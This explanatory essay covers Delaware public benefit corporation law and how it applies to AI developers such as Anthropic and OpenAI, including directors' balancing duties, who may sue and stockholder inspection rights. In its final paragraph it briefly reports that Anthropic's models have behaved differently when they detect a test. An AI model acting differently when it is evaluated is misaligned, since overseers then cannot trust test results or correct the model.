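# The Delaware Public Benefit Corporation and the Governance of AI Companies

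## What is a public benefit corporation, and why do AI companies use one?

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose founding document names a benefit to the public, and whose directors must weigh that benefit alongside its stockholders' financial interests. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, added the form to its corporation law in 2013. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers of artificial intelligence, now use it. Few other PBCs trade on a stock exchange. Those that do are all much smaller, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). They include the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems.

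A PBC is an ordinary Delaware corporation with a few rules changed, so the ordinary rules have to come first.

### How a Delaware corporation works

People who invest in a corporation receive stock in return. These stockholders do not run the company themselves but elect a board of directors, which chooses the chief executive, oversees management and makes the largest decisions. Founders create the company by filing a charter (formally the certificate of incorporation) with the state. The charter sets the company's purpose and the classes of stock it may issue, which can carry very different rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which registered the company's stock for sale to the public, describes Class A stock with one vote per share and Class N stock, held mainly by business partners, with almost no voting rights. Other classes carry votes but no claim on the company's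 money. Someone can therefore own a large part of a company's value and have little say in it, or the reverse.

Directors owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its stockholders. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and deliberate properly before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the interests of the company and its stockholders ahead of their own. A stockholder who thinks directors have broken these duties can sue. If the harm fell on the company, the claim belongs to the company, and the stockholder brings a derivative suit on its behalf. Because the board normally decides whether the company sues, the stockholder must first ask the board to act or show that asking would be futile. *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*, a practice note for lawyers (Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, 2020), describes the same requirement for PBCs.

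Most such suits go to the Court of Chancery, a Delaware trial court where a single judge decides the facts without a jury. The judge gives written reasons and can order a company to undo what it did. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state of incorporation governs relations among a corporation, its directors and its stockholders, wherever the company has its offices. Delaware law therefore governs a dispute between Anthropic's stockholders and its board, even though the company works from San Francisco.

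The standard of review determines how closely a judge examines a board's decision, and it often determines who wins the case. Courts usually apply the business judgment rule. They presume that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company, and they leave the decision alone if any rational business purpose can explain it. A plaintiff can overcome the presumption, for instance by showing that most of the directors who approved the decision had a personal interest in it. The court then applies entire fairness, the strictest standard, which requires the directors to prove that both the process and the price were fair. Enhanced scrutiny is an intermediate standard that courts use when a board defends the company against a takeover. It requires the directors to show that they had a proper corporate objective and that their response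 was reasonable.

### Whom an ordinary board serves

The directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation are supposed to pursue its long-run value for the stockholders. The best-known modern statement of this rule is Chancellor William Chandler's decision in a lawsuit over craigslist, the classified advertising website.

Craigslist was a for-profit company that behaved in many ways like a community service. Nearly all its listings were free, and it charged only for job postings in certain cities and apartment listings in New York. According to *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (Chandler, 2010), it had three stockholders. Craig Newmark, the founder, owned 42.6 percent, and James Buckmaster, the chief executive, owned 29 percent. The auction company eBay had bought the remaining 28.4 percent in 2004, in a deal that paid Newmark and Buckmaster $8 million each. In 2007 eBay launched a rival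 classifieds site, as its agreement with them allowed. Newmark and Buckmaster asked eBay to sell its stake. When it refused, they adopted three measures against it on January 1, 2008.

One measure was a rights plan, or "poison pill", which makes it ruinously expensive for anyone to build up a large block of stock. It kept eBay from buying more shares and from selling its holding in one piece. Chandler applied enhanced scrutiny and rescinded it. Newmark and Buckmaster also staggered the board, so that its three seats came up for election in different years and eBay could no longer fill one of them by itself. They gained no money from this and Delaware law expressly permits it, so Chandler reviewed it under the business judgment rule and upheld it. Finally, craigslist offered new shares to any stockholder who gave it a right of first refusal over their stock. Newmark and Buckmaster accepted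 and eBay declined, which reduced eBay's stake to 24.9 percent. Because the two men had approved the offer as directors and benefited from it as stockholders, Chandler applied entire fairness and rescinded it.

The case became famous for their defence of the poison pill, which they argued would protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths, when their heirs might sell to eBay. Chandler wrote that he admired their wish to serve communities, but that they had chosen a for-profit corporation and taken a stockholder's money. Directors of such a corporation, he wrote, must try to increase its value for its stockholders: "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that."

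It is possible to read too much into that sentence. Chandler could have ruled against Newmark and Buckmaster without any general statement about corporate purpose, because he also found as fact that they had adopted the pill to punish eBay, that they had failed to prove craigslist had a distinctive culture, and that the pill would not have protected one. eBay's suit did not challenge the free listings. Chandler also explained in the opinion that, under the business judgment rule, the court will not question a rational judgment that charitable gifts, higher wages or a particular corporate culture will eventually benefit stockholders. The board of an ordinary company therefore has wide discretion. It could, for example, hold back a product it thought dangerous and cite the risk of lawsuits, regulatory action or damage to the company's reputation. It becomes legally vulnerable when it announces,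 as craigslist's directors did, that it is not pursuing stockholder value, and a stockholder objects.

Directors lose most of that freedom when the company is being sold. This rule comes from *Revlon Inc v MacAndrews And Forbes Holdings Inc*, a 1986 Delaware Supreme Court decision about a takeover fight over the cosmetics maker Revlon. A hostile bidder, Pantry Pride, had raised its offer in steps to $56.25 a share. Revlon's board preferred Forstmann, a friendlier buyer offering $57.25. To close the deal, the board gave Forstmann an option to buy two Revlon divisions for $100–175 million less than Revlon's own bankers said they were worth, and promised not to deal with anyone else. One of the board's reasons was that Forstmann would support the price of notes Revlon had issued earlier, whose holders were threatening to sue.

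The court blocked these arrangements. It held that once the break-up of the company was inevitable, the directors became "auctioneers charged with getting the best price for the stockholders". A board may ordinarily consider other groups if stockholders also benefit, but not during an auction. The argument that helping other groups benefits stockholders in the long run fails here, because a cash buyout ends their stake in the company. The rule remains in force, and Faegre Drinker's *Revlon Duties* (2022), a law firm guide updated in June 2026, traces directors' obligations in a sale to this line of decisions.

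Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the more recent example of Elon Musk's 2022 bid for Twitter. Musk offered far more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth. In Gadinis's view, the gap was so large that refusing the offer would have breached the directors' fiduciary duties, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate.

### What Delaware added in 2013

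Founders who wanted outside investors could thus pursue a purpose other than profit only as long as they could plausibly say that it would eventually reward stockholders. They could not admit to sacrificing stockholders' returns, and a high enough bid for the company could end their pursuit of the purpose.

The PBC provisions took effect on August 1, 2013. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo contrast them with these two cases and call the change "an enormous advantage" for a company with public aims. Both in running the company and in selling it, the directors of a PBC must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. The named benefit does not take priority, so a board that stopped pursuing a return for stockholders would also fail to balance these interests. In most other respects,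 a PBC follows the same law as any other Delaware corporation, has the same kind of board, and is subject to the same court.

People often confuse the form with "B Corp" certification, a private label that B Lab, a nonprofit organisation, awards to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. A company becomes a PBC by filing with the state, which changes its directors' legal duties. The Delaware Code's subchapter *Public Benefit Corporations* allows a company to commit itself in its charter or bylaws to outside certification but does not require it, so a company can be a PBC without any outside body ever having assessed its conduct.

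Unlike a nonprofit, which has no stockholders and may not distribute its surplus to private owners, a PBC can sell stock and pay dividends. It gets no tax exemption for its stated purpose, and it avoids some of the disclosure required of tax-exempt organizations. The programmer Willison (2026), looking for past versions of Anthropic's mission statement to compare with OpenAI's, noted that Anthropic, as a PBC, does not have to file public documents with the tax authorities every year as a nonprofit does. Delaware also forbids nonprofit corporations without stock from merging with PBCs.

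### Why an AI developer would want the form

Building the most capable AI systems costs more than donors are likely to give. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, according to the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It had also committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Investors who provide this much money expect stock and a return on it, which a nonprofit cannot offer. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit business four years later.

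These companies also say that their product could do grave harm to people who never bought it. Anthropic explains its use of the form by pointing to externalities, which are costs or benefits that a transaction imposes on outsiders who did not agree to it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over what it does to them, but the general public cannot. Anthropic expects the externalities of AI to be unusually large, from economic disruption to threats to humanity as a whole, and thinks that law and custom have not yet adapted to them. It writes that PBC status gives its board "legal latitude" to weigh such effects against stockholders' interests, for example in deciding whether to deploy a particular system. It still competes in the market because its safety research depends on building frontier models, which commercial success helps pay for. It therefore wants investors,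 but also the freedom to make decisions that may lower their returns.

The public benefit named in Anthropic's charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The wording has changed once, and Willison found that the 2021 version used the phrase "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". OpenAI's business became OpenAI Group PBC in October 2025. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote that it has the same mission as its nonprofit parent, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the work humans can) "benefits all of humanity".

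Unlike a slogan, these commitments have legal standing. Google printed "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 investor prospectus, but, as Ortutay observes, the phrase was not binding. However, the AI companies' stated benefits are extremely broad. A board could cite the long-term benefit of humanity to justify withholding a powerful model, or to justify releasing it quickly because it might help cure diseases.

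The form probably makes little difference to most decisions. Anthropic says that public benefit and commercial success rarely conflict from day to day, and when they align, the business judgment rule would protect an ordinary corporation's board just as well. PBC status matters in rarer cases, such as when a board wants to shelve a finished and profitable system with no prospect of making the money back, or to reject a high offer from a buyer it does not trust. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

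It is unclear whether the companies would use this freedom, since permission to give up revenue is not evidence that they plan to do so. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing, the company plays down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and rules out slowing down unless its competitors do too. But a company has to reassure investors in a share prospectus, so the filing's tone is weak evidence of what the board would do in an emergency.

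A PBC keeps the incentives of an ordinary corporation. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors, and companies often pay directors partly in stock. The people the charter is meant to benefit can do none of these things. Anthropic gave this as its reason for thinking PBC status was not enough by itself, and created a trust with the power to choose directors. OpenAI left its nonprofit parent in control.

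## What does the Delaware statute require of directors?

Delaware's rules for PBCs are in sections 361 to 368 of the Delaware General Corporation Law (DGCL). Under section 361, a PBC must follow the rest of the DGCL except where these sections impose additional or different requirements. Section 368 leaves the law for other corporations almost entirely unchanged, so the craigslist decision still applies to an ordinary company's board. Section 365 sets out the directors' duties, and the legislature has amended it only once, in 2020. The most recent amendments to the DGCL, in the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill 353* (2026), took effect on August 1, 2026 and did not change the PBC rules.

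These rules give directors more freedom than the model law proposed by B Lab, which campaigned for such laws across the country. In *The Public Benefit Corporation Guidebook*, the Delaware lawyer Alexander (2016) recalls that he chaired the bar committee that recommends changes to the DGCL when B Lab brought it the model law. The members were sceptical because they thought ordinary regulation should deal with the harm companies do, and they feared that managers would abuse wider discretion to fend off takeovers. The governor and the secretary of state encouraged them to look into the idea, and they eventually recommended a version with looser reporting rules and less room to challenge a board's decisions in court. Alexander helped draft that version and later went to work for B Lab, so he writes as both an insider and an advocate.

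### Naming a public benefit

Under section 362, a PBC's charter must state in its heading that the company is a PBC and identify one or more "specific public benefits" that the company will promote. A public benefit is a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on one or more categories of people, entities, communities or interests. Benefits to stockholders as stockholders do not count. The Delaware Code lists artistic, charitable, cultural, economic, educational, environmental, literary, medical, religious, scientific and technological effects, but only as examples.

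This definition excludes very little. An AI developer could name the discovery of new medicines, cheap tutoring for schoolchildren or the prevention of AI-assisted cyberattacks as its public benefit. The benefit need not outweigh the harm the company does elsewhere, since a positive effect on one category of people is enough.

The statute also does not say how specific the benefit must be. Alexander advises companies to choose something narrower than a general promise to do good, but broad enough that they will not have to amend the charter whenever the business changes. A company that feeds schoolchildren, for example, should name nutritious school meals but not its current method of providing them. Anthropic's charter names a specific activity, developing and maintaining advanced AI, but the broadest possible beneficiary, humanity. That probably satisfies section 362. Alexander suggests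 the drafters may have thought that a duty towards everyone a company affects was too vague to hold directors to, and that a named benefit would be harder to avoid. A benefit to all of humanity is about as vague as that duty, so Anthropic's charter gives up much of the advantage of naming a benefit.

The statute also requires a PBC to disclose its status to investors. The original 2013 law, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, required every PBC to include "public benefit corporation" or an abbreviation of it in its name. That is now optional, though Anthropic, PBC and OpenAI Group PBC both do it. A company that leaves it out must tell people who acquire newly issued shares that it is a PBC, unless federal securities registration already covers the offering or the company's stock. Section 364 requires a conspicuous note on every stock certificate,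 and section 366 requires a reminder in every notice of a stockholders' meeting. An investor in a PBC would therefore struggle to argue, as eBay did about craigslist, that the company had taken its money on ordinary for-profit terms.

### Balancing three interests

Section 365(a) sets out the directors' central duty, known as the balancing requirement. In running the company, the board must balance stockholders' "pecuniary interests" against both the benefit named in the charter and the "best interests" of the people the company affects.

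The statute counts only the financial interests of stockholders but puts no such limit on the interests of everyone else. It does not define who is "materially affected". Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo give employees, creditors, customers and suppliers as examples, but the phrase could also cover people who have no dealings with the company.

Suppose that an AI company's board is deciding whether to release a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Stockholders would gain revenue from the release but could lose money if it led to lawsuits. Those affected include customers who would use the model to repair their systems, programmers whose work it might replace, and hospitals or banks that criminals might attack with it. If the charter names the long-term benefit of humanity, the board must also consider whether the release would make later, more powerful systems safer or more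 dangerous.

Section 365 does not specify how much weight the board should give each of these considerations. Alexander suggests treating the requirement as three goals: a competitive return for stockholders, a net positive impact on society and the environment, and a net positive impact on the named benefit. This is a sensible guide for a board, but it is more demanding than the statute. The statute mentions neither a competitive return nor a net positive impact, so a board could balance the three interests and still knowingly leave one group worse off.

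### What makes a balancing decision lawful

Section 365(b) limits the duty in two ways. First, directors owe no duty under the PBC rules to anyone who has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. A person defrauded or put out of work by an AI system therefore cannot sue the directors for balancing badly. Without this limit, a charter that names humanity as its beneficiary might have given everyone alive a claim. The limit covers only duties that arise from the PBC rules, so an injured person can still sue the company under negligence or consumer protection law, for example. Under section 367, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over the balancing itself.

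The rest of section 365(b) protects directors against those stockholders. A director who makes a balancing decision satisfies his or her fiduciary duties if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

A decision fails the last condition only if no sensible person would have approved it. It can pass even if a better decision was available or most sensible people would have decided otherwise. Alexander traces the statute's phrase to the Delaware Supreme Court, which used nearly the same words to explain what an irrational decision is. Irrationality is the outer limit of the business judgment rule, so section 365(b) in effect writes that rule into the statute and applies it to balancing. To show how far the rule goes, Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo cite *Caremark*, a 1996 Court of Chancery decision about directors' duty of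 oversight. Under *Caremark*, directors are not liable even for a decision that a stockholder thinks stupid or egregious, as long as they used a rational process or made a good-faith effort to advance the company's interests.

An AI company's board would very rarely fail this test, because well-informed people disagree widely about how dangerous AI systems are. Plenty of sensible people would approve if a board held back a finished model for a year and lost billions of dollars in revenue, and others would approve if it released the same model over the objections of its own safety staff. A decision might fail if the directors believed that a model would help terrorists build a biological weapon and published it anyway, with almost nothing to gain.

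The other two conditions are therefore more likely to matter in practice. A board that approved a release without asking for the results of the company's safety tests might not have been informed. A director with a large personal stake in a chip supplier would not be disinterested in a decision to buy that supplier's chips. Alexander calls the balancing requirement "largely procedural" for this reason. It affects how directors reach a decision but leaves the outcome to them. B Lab's model law, by contrast, expressly allows plaintiffs to challenge the substance of decisions that affect people outside the company.

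### Directors who own stock

To rely on section 365(b), directors must be disinterested. But directors of a PBC usually own stock in the company, so they have a financial interest when they weigh stockholders' returns against the public benefit. If that counted as a conflict of interest, hardly any director of an AI company could rely on the section.

In 2020 the legislature rewrote section 365(c) so that a director's ownership of stock in the company does not by itself create a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would also create one in an ordinary corporation. The Delaware General Assembly (2020) presented this as a clarification in its synopsis of the bill, and Alexander had argued for the same reading four years earlier. In an ordinary corporation, courts generally treat directors' stock as a sign that they share the stockholders' interests. A conflict arises when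 directors stand to receive something that other stockholders will not, such as a better price for their own shares in a merger.

At an AI company, a founder with stock worth billions of dollars can therefore vote to release a profitable but risky model and still count as disinterested. The rule is probably necessary, since without it courts would have to examine almost every balancing decision under their strictest standard. But it also means that courts disregard the personal interest most likely to tempt directors away from the mission.

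### Money damages

Section 365(c) also determines, together with section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, whether directors who fail to balance are personally liable for money damages. Section 102(b)(7) allows any Delaware corporation to include a clause in its charter that frees directors from paying money damages for a breach of fiduciary duty. The clause can cover carelessness, but not disloyalty, acts "not in good faith", intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law, unlawful dividends or an improper personal benefit.

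A failure to balance could have counted as either carelessness or bad faith. Suppose that directors with no conflict of interest release a model without considering the people it might harm, and the company then loses billions of dollars in lawsuits. A stockholder sues the directors on the company's behalf. If the directors were merely careless, the charter clause protects them. If they deliberately ignored a duty the statute imposes, the stockholder could argue that they acted in bad faith, and the clause would not protect them.

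The 2013 law let a charter provide that a failure to balance was not bad faith or disloyalty if the director had no conflict of interest, and Alexander advised every PBC to consider such a provision. The Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 256*, enacted in 2020, reversed the default. Unless the charter provides otherwise, such a failure no longer counts as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of section 102(b)(7) or of section 145, which governs when a company may cover its directors' legal costs and losses.

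In the example, the directors would now most likely pay nothing if the company's charter contains the usual clause under section 102(b)(7). The clause is needed because section 365(c) does not remove damages on its own. The stockholder might still argue that the directors committed a "knowing violation of law", since section 365(c) mentions only bad faith and disloyalty. A court would probably be reluctant to accept this argument, because it would undo much of what the legislature did in 2020. Officers have less protection than directors, because a charter cannot free them from damages in a suit brought on the company's behalf. This limit also applies to a chief executive who sits on the board, for actions taken as chief executive.

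A stockholder who cannot get damages has to ask for an injunction, a court order requiring the board to do something or to stop. An injunction could be useful before a company releases a dangerous model, if the stockholder learned of the plan in time. It would be much less useful afterwards, particularly if the company had published the model for anyone to download.

A company that wanted its directors to face more risk could use the exception at the end of section 365(c) and provide in its charter that a failure to balance counts as bad faith or disloyalty. This would expose directors to damages even if they had no conflict. But fewer people might then agree to serve on the board, and those who did might become very cautious about anything a stockholder could attack, including a decision to give up revenue for safety.

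### Reporting to stockholders

Section 366 requires a PBC to give its stockholders a statement, at least once every two years, about how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of whether the company succeeded.

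The board sets the goals, chooses the measures and assesses the result. The company does not have to publish the statement or have anyone check it. B Lab's stricter model law requires a public report each year, based on a third-party standard.

Section 366(c) allows a company's charter or bylaws to require more frequent statements, their public release, or the use of an outside standard or certification. An AI developer could commit to reporting every year, or before each major model release, since two years is a long time in this industry. It could commit to publishing the statement on its website, with the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities. It could also measure itself against an outside standard for managing AI risk, or have an independent testing organisation certify its safety practices. A charter provision is harder to abandon than a voluntary practice, because the board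 cannot amend the charter without a stockholder vote.

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) goes beyond the statutory minimum. The company published it and plans to issue one every year, and the report ends with a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors. But Anthropic chose the criteria for assessing itself. Its president, Daniela Amodei, writes in the foreword that the report sets out "how we define success" against the charter. The company uses five "pillars": solving the technical problems of AI safety, making safety a universal practice backed by law, strengthening democracy and global stability, expanding prosperity, and sharing AI's benefits with everyone.

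Some of these goals are hard to use to measure the company's conduct. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* web page describes its goal for democracy as a world in which democracies "hold the lead in AI". Anthropic could do everything right and still not bring that about, or it could happen with little help from Anthropic. People also disagree about whether an AI race between countries benefits humanity. Amodei's foreword gives more concrete evidence, including more than 33,000 serious security flaws that defenders found with Anthropic's model Claude, and an Ebola situation report that now takes the World Health Organization's Africa office under an hour instead of up to a day. These are real benefits, but judging whether the board struck a reasonable balance would also require an account of the harms and of how much revenue the company gave up.

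Sarah Kreps, the Cornell professor, doubts that AI companies can judge this themselves. She told Ortutay that people in Silicon Valley "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity", and might not ask the right questions about how to measure it. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, expects more from the stock market. A listed company has to answer investors' questions because securities law requires disclosure and because it wants their trust. That may produce more information than section 366 does, although investors will mostly ask about things that affect the share price.

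### Does the statute permit or oblige?

Descriptions of the PBC form differ on whether directors may or must pursue the public benefit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an earlier explanation of its governance, states that Delaware law "expressly permits" directors to balance the three interests. An article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, similarly says the form "allows" the board to pursue them together. But Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus says the company is "required to balance" them. Alexander thinks that directors "not only may, but must" do so.

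The statute's wording supports Alexander, because it would make no sense if balancing were optional. Under section 365(a) the board "shall" manage the company in a way that balances the three interests, whereas the optional parts use "may". Section 367 refers to a "balancing requirement" and regulates lawsuits to enforce it, and section 365(c) deals with the consequences of a "failure to satisfy" it.

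The statute requires directors to weigh the mission, but not to favour it. It does not rank the three interests, and section 365(b) protects almost any decision by an informed and disinterested board. Once directors have weighed all three, they may lawfully put safety ahead of profit or profit ahead of safety. People who call the form permissive are right about the outcome, even if they understate what the board must do first.

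Some lawyers have looked for a stronger obligation in the word "balance". B Lab's model law requires directors only to "consider" the various interests, which they could do by discussing an interest and then disregarding it. Balancing interests arguably means giving each at least some weight. Alexander thinks this reading is probably correct but makes little practical difference, given how much section 365(b) protects directors.

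Directors would most clearly breach the duty by dropping one of the three interests altogether. Alexander, and later Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, conclude that to prove a breach, a stockholder would have to show that the board had stopped pursuing one of them, had pursued it so feebly that it was consciously disregarding it, or had made a trade-off that no rational person would make. An AI company's board would therefore be in breach if it never discussed the public benefit or if it gave up on stockholders' returns.

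The sale of Twitter illustrates how much discretion the statute leaves directors. If Twitter had been a PBC, Ortutay writes, its board could have had to consider more than the price. The directors would have needed to weigh how Elon Musk's ownership might affect public debate, but they could then lawfully have either accepted or rejected his offer. Kreps raises a similar possibility for AI companies, which have made their models more careful about dangerous requests but now compete with open Chinese models that are likely to answer almost anything. If a board loosened safeguards in response, after an informed discussion of the risks, section 365 would protect that decision as fully as a decision to keep them.

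## Who can enforce the public benefit, and who can remove it?

Only stockholders with a minimum holding can sue over how a PBC's board balances its three interests. Stockholders can also vote to remove the public benefit from the charter, once the board has proposed the change. Since 2020, this has required only an ordinary majority, unless the charter sets a higher threshold.

### Who may sue

Under Section 367 of the Delaware Code, plaintiffs can sue to enforce the balancing requirement only if they own, individually or together, at least 2 percent of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national securities exchange, the threshold is 2 percent or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less. Customers, employees and members of the public cannot sue under this section unless they also own enough stock, and the PBC provisions give no attorney general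 or other official a role in enforcing the balance.

The original section 367, in the Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 122*, set a minimum holding for stockholders who sue, but it mentioned only derivative suits. A stockholder could therefore have argued that the minimum did not apply to a direct suit, which claims that directors harmed the stockholders themselves and not the company. In 2020 the legislature extended the minimum to "any individual, derivative or any other type of action".

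Small stockholders can still bring other kinds of lawsuit. The owner of a single share could sue over a founder's self-dealing, or ask a court to make the board issue a section 366 statement it had failed to send. Someone who bought stock because of false claims about safety testing might also have a case for damages under federal securities law.

### The threshold at Anthropic

While Anthropic was private, the 2 percent rule applied in full. According to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), Anthropic's last private funding round, in May 2026, valued it at $965 billion. Two percent of that is about $19.3 billion. Amazon, which owned nearly 15 percent of Anthropic by the time it listed, and Google, which owned almost 14 percent, were among the few investors with stakes that large. OpenAI has not listed its stock, so its stockholders still need the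 full 2 percent.

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, selling shares to the public at $83 each. At that price, about 24,100 shares are worth $2 million. Two percent of the company would have cost about $30 billion, or 15,000 times as much, based on its valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion. The number of shares a plaintiff needs changes with the market price because the statute values the holding on the day of the suit. The stock opened at $111.50 on its first day (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), and at that price about 17,900 shares would have been enough. At half the offering price, a plaintiff would need about 48,200.

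A determined group of critics could now meet the threshold. Constantin also reports that on the day before trading began, scientists signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". A hundred people who agreed with them could together qualify by buying $20,000 of stock each, and they could sell it after the case.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, however, could not qualify to sue by itself. Ortutay explains that its Class T stock is a single share that it cannot sell and that has no economic rights. That share is far less than 2 percent of the company's stock and has no market value. The trust can replace directors, but to sue over the balance it would have to join stockholders who own enough ordinary stock.

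### Who would want to sue

The listing made it much cheaper to qualify to sue, but gave stockholders little more reason to do so. In a derivative suit, any damages go to the company, so the plaintiffs gain only through the value of their shares. A stockholder with $2 million of shares in a $1.5 trillion company would gain about $1,300 if the company recovered $1 billion. Lawyers often bring these cases at their own expense, hoping for a fee from the recovery. They have less reason to do so here because section 365(c) and the usual charter clause make damages for a failure to balance unlikely.

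Stockholders who do sue may want the board to pay less attention to the mission. Section 365(a) also protects their financial interests, so an investor could claim that the board gave up too much revenue for safety. Delaware has few decisions on the subject, even though nearly two dozen PBCs trade publicly or plan to do so soon, according to the law firm Weil. In July 2026, the Court of Chancery dismissed one case, *Drakes Landing*, in which stockholders of MPower Financing, a PBC, had objected to a deal that gave two of its lenders control of the company (Morrison Foerster, 2026). That dispute concerned the treatment of investors in a financing, not harm to the public.

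Large, diversified funds might have a better reason to defend the mission. Alexander calls them "universal owners" because they own a piece of almost the whole market. If one company profits by harming the rest of the economy, such a fund can lose more on its other holdings than it gains on that one. A pension fund with shares in banks, hospitals and power companies might therefore want an AI developer to hold back a model that criminals could use against all of them. Pension funds sometimes bring derivative suits in Delaware, and many would easily meet the $2 million threshold. But to sue, a fund would have to believe that the model was dangerous and that a court was likely to act.

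### What else a plaintiff would need

Critics who buy stock in order to sue cannot challenge decisions the board has already made. Section 327, which section 367 leaves in place, limits derivative suits to people who owned stock at the time of the conduct they challenge, or who inherited it or received it similarly. Someone who first bought Anthropic stock in December 2026 could not bring a derivative suit over a model it released that October.

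The plaintiffs must also ask the board to act, or show that asking would be futile. Under Delaware case law, they can show this with specific facts suggesting that at least half the directors could not judge the claim impartially, perhaps because they benefited personally or face a substantial likelihood of liability. On Anthropic's seven-member board, that would be four directors. The protection from damages also helps the board here, because directors who would owe nothing for failing to balance the required interests have less personal stake in the lawsuit.

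Even then, the plaintiffs would face the lenient test in section 365(b), and could usually win no more than an injunction.

### What a stockholder can find out first

Section 220 of the DGCL gives stockholders a right to inspect certain company records. It sets no minimum holding, so one share is enough. Stockholders often use it before filing a derivative suit or class action, as the law firm Cooley (2025) notes, because a judge will dismiss a complaint that lacks specific facts. A derivative plaintiff usually can't demand evidence from the other side through discovery until the complaint has survived a motion to dismiss.

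Delaware courts once limited these inspections mostly to formal documents, such as board minutes. Over time, the courts extended inspections to emails and text messages, some many years old, and made it easier for stockholders to show a proper purpose. Stockholders still had to show that the records were "necessary and essential" to that purpose, but according to Goodwin (2025), another law firm, some pressed aggressively for documents that they would ordinarily get only through discovery.

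The legislature responded with the Delaware State Senate's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025), which took effect on March 25, 2025, and also changed the rules on conflicts of interest. Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2025) explains that the act gave "books and records" a statutory definition that greatly narrows what a stockholder can normally inspect. The definition covers the charter and bylaws, minutes of board and committee meetings, materials given to the board or a committee in connection with actions it took, and recent communications to stockholders generally. JD Supra's *Amendment of Section 220 of the Delaware General Corporate Law* lists further items, including three years of annual financial statements and directors' and officers' independence questionnaires. The definition does not include ordinary emails or text messages.

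A stockholder who requests records must act in good faith and for a proper purpose, describe the purpose and the records with "reasonable particularity", and ask only for records that specifically relate to that purpose. Investigating possible wrongdoing is a proper purpose, but the stockholder needs some credible evidence of wrongdoing.

A judge can still order a company to produce records beyond the list in some circumstances. If the company has no board minutes, for example, the judge can order it to produce records that serve the same function. To get other documents, the stockholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary and essential.

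### Could a stockholder see safety tests and incident reports?

The statutory list does not mention safety records, so a stockholder's access to them would depend mainly on whether the board received them. Suppose an AI company's directors vote to release a model after reading a 20-page summary of its safety tests. The board received the summary in connection with an action it took, so a stockholder with a proper purpose could probably inspect it, along with the minutes of the meeting. The stockholder probably could not inspect the thousands of pages of test results behind the summary if the directors never received them.

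It is less clear whether a stockholder could inspect an incident report. If the directors received a report that a model had helped someone break into a hospital's computers, and then voted to restrict the model, the report would be covered. If they read it and did nothing, the company could argue that the report was not connected with any action they took. The minutes would still be open to inspection and might show that the directors had discussed it. But if engineers dealt with the incident among themselves, their messages would be neither minutes nor board materials. The stockholder would then have to show a compelling need for the messages, which is difficult without knowing what they contain.

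The same problem arises if executives decide on releases without a board vote. A company could keep most of its safety evidence out of reach by leaving these decisions to management. This would carry some legal risk, because Delaware judges have sometimes inferred that a board never considered a subject if its minutes don't mention it. Minutes that never mentioned safety testing could help a stockholder argue that the directors were not informed, and so could not rely on section 365(b).

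Careful records help a board limit what stockholders can inspect. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) concludes that section 220 is still a viable tool for stockholders, but that companies with thorough and consistent board documents can take advantage of the new limits on inspection. An AI company could answer a request with detailed minutes and a well-prepared summary, and refuse to hand over its internal messages. Boards therefore have a reason to review safety evidence formally, but also to have someone else condense it before they see it.

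Even a successful request may not inform the public. According to Goodwin, courts before the amendments generally let companies redact irrelevant information and restrict how stockholders used what they received, and the amended statute allows both. An AI company would have good reason to remove details that could help someone build a weapon, but it could also use confidentiality terms to keep embarrassing test results out of the press.

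Inspection also cannot reveal what a company never recorded. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, considers monitoring and reporting failures the weakest part of Anthropic's self-governance. He notes that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its monitoring does not cover all deployments, that its models have behaved differently when they detect a test, and that the company may lose track of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. A stockholder could therefore obtain every document the board had seen and still not learn about a serious failure.

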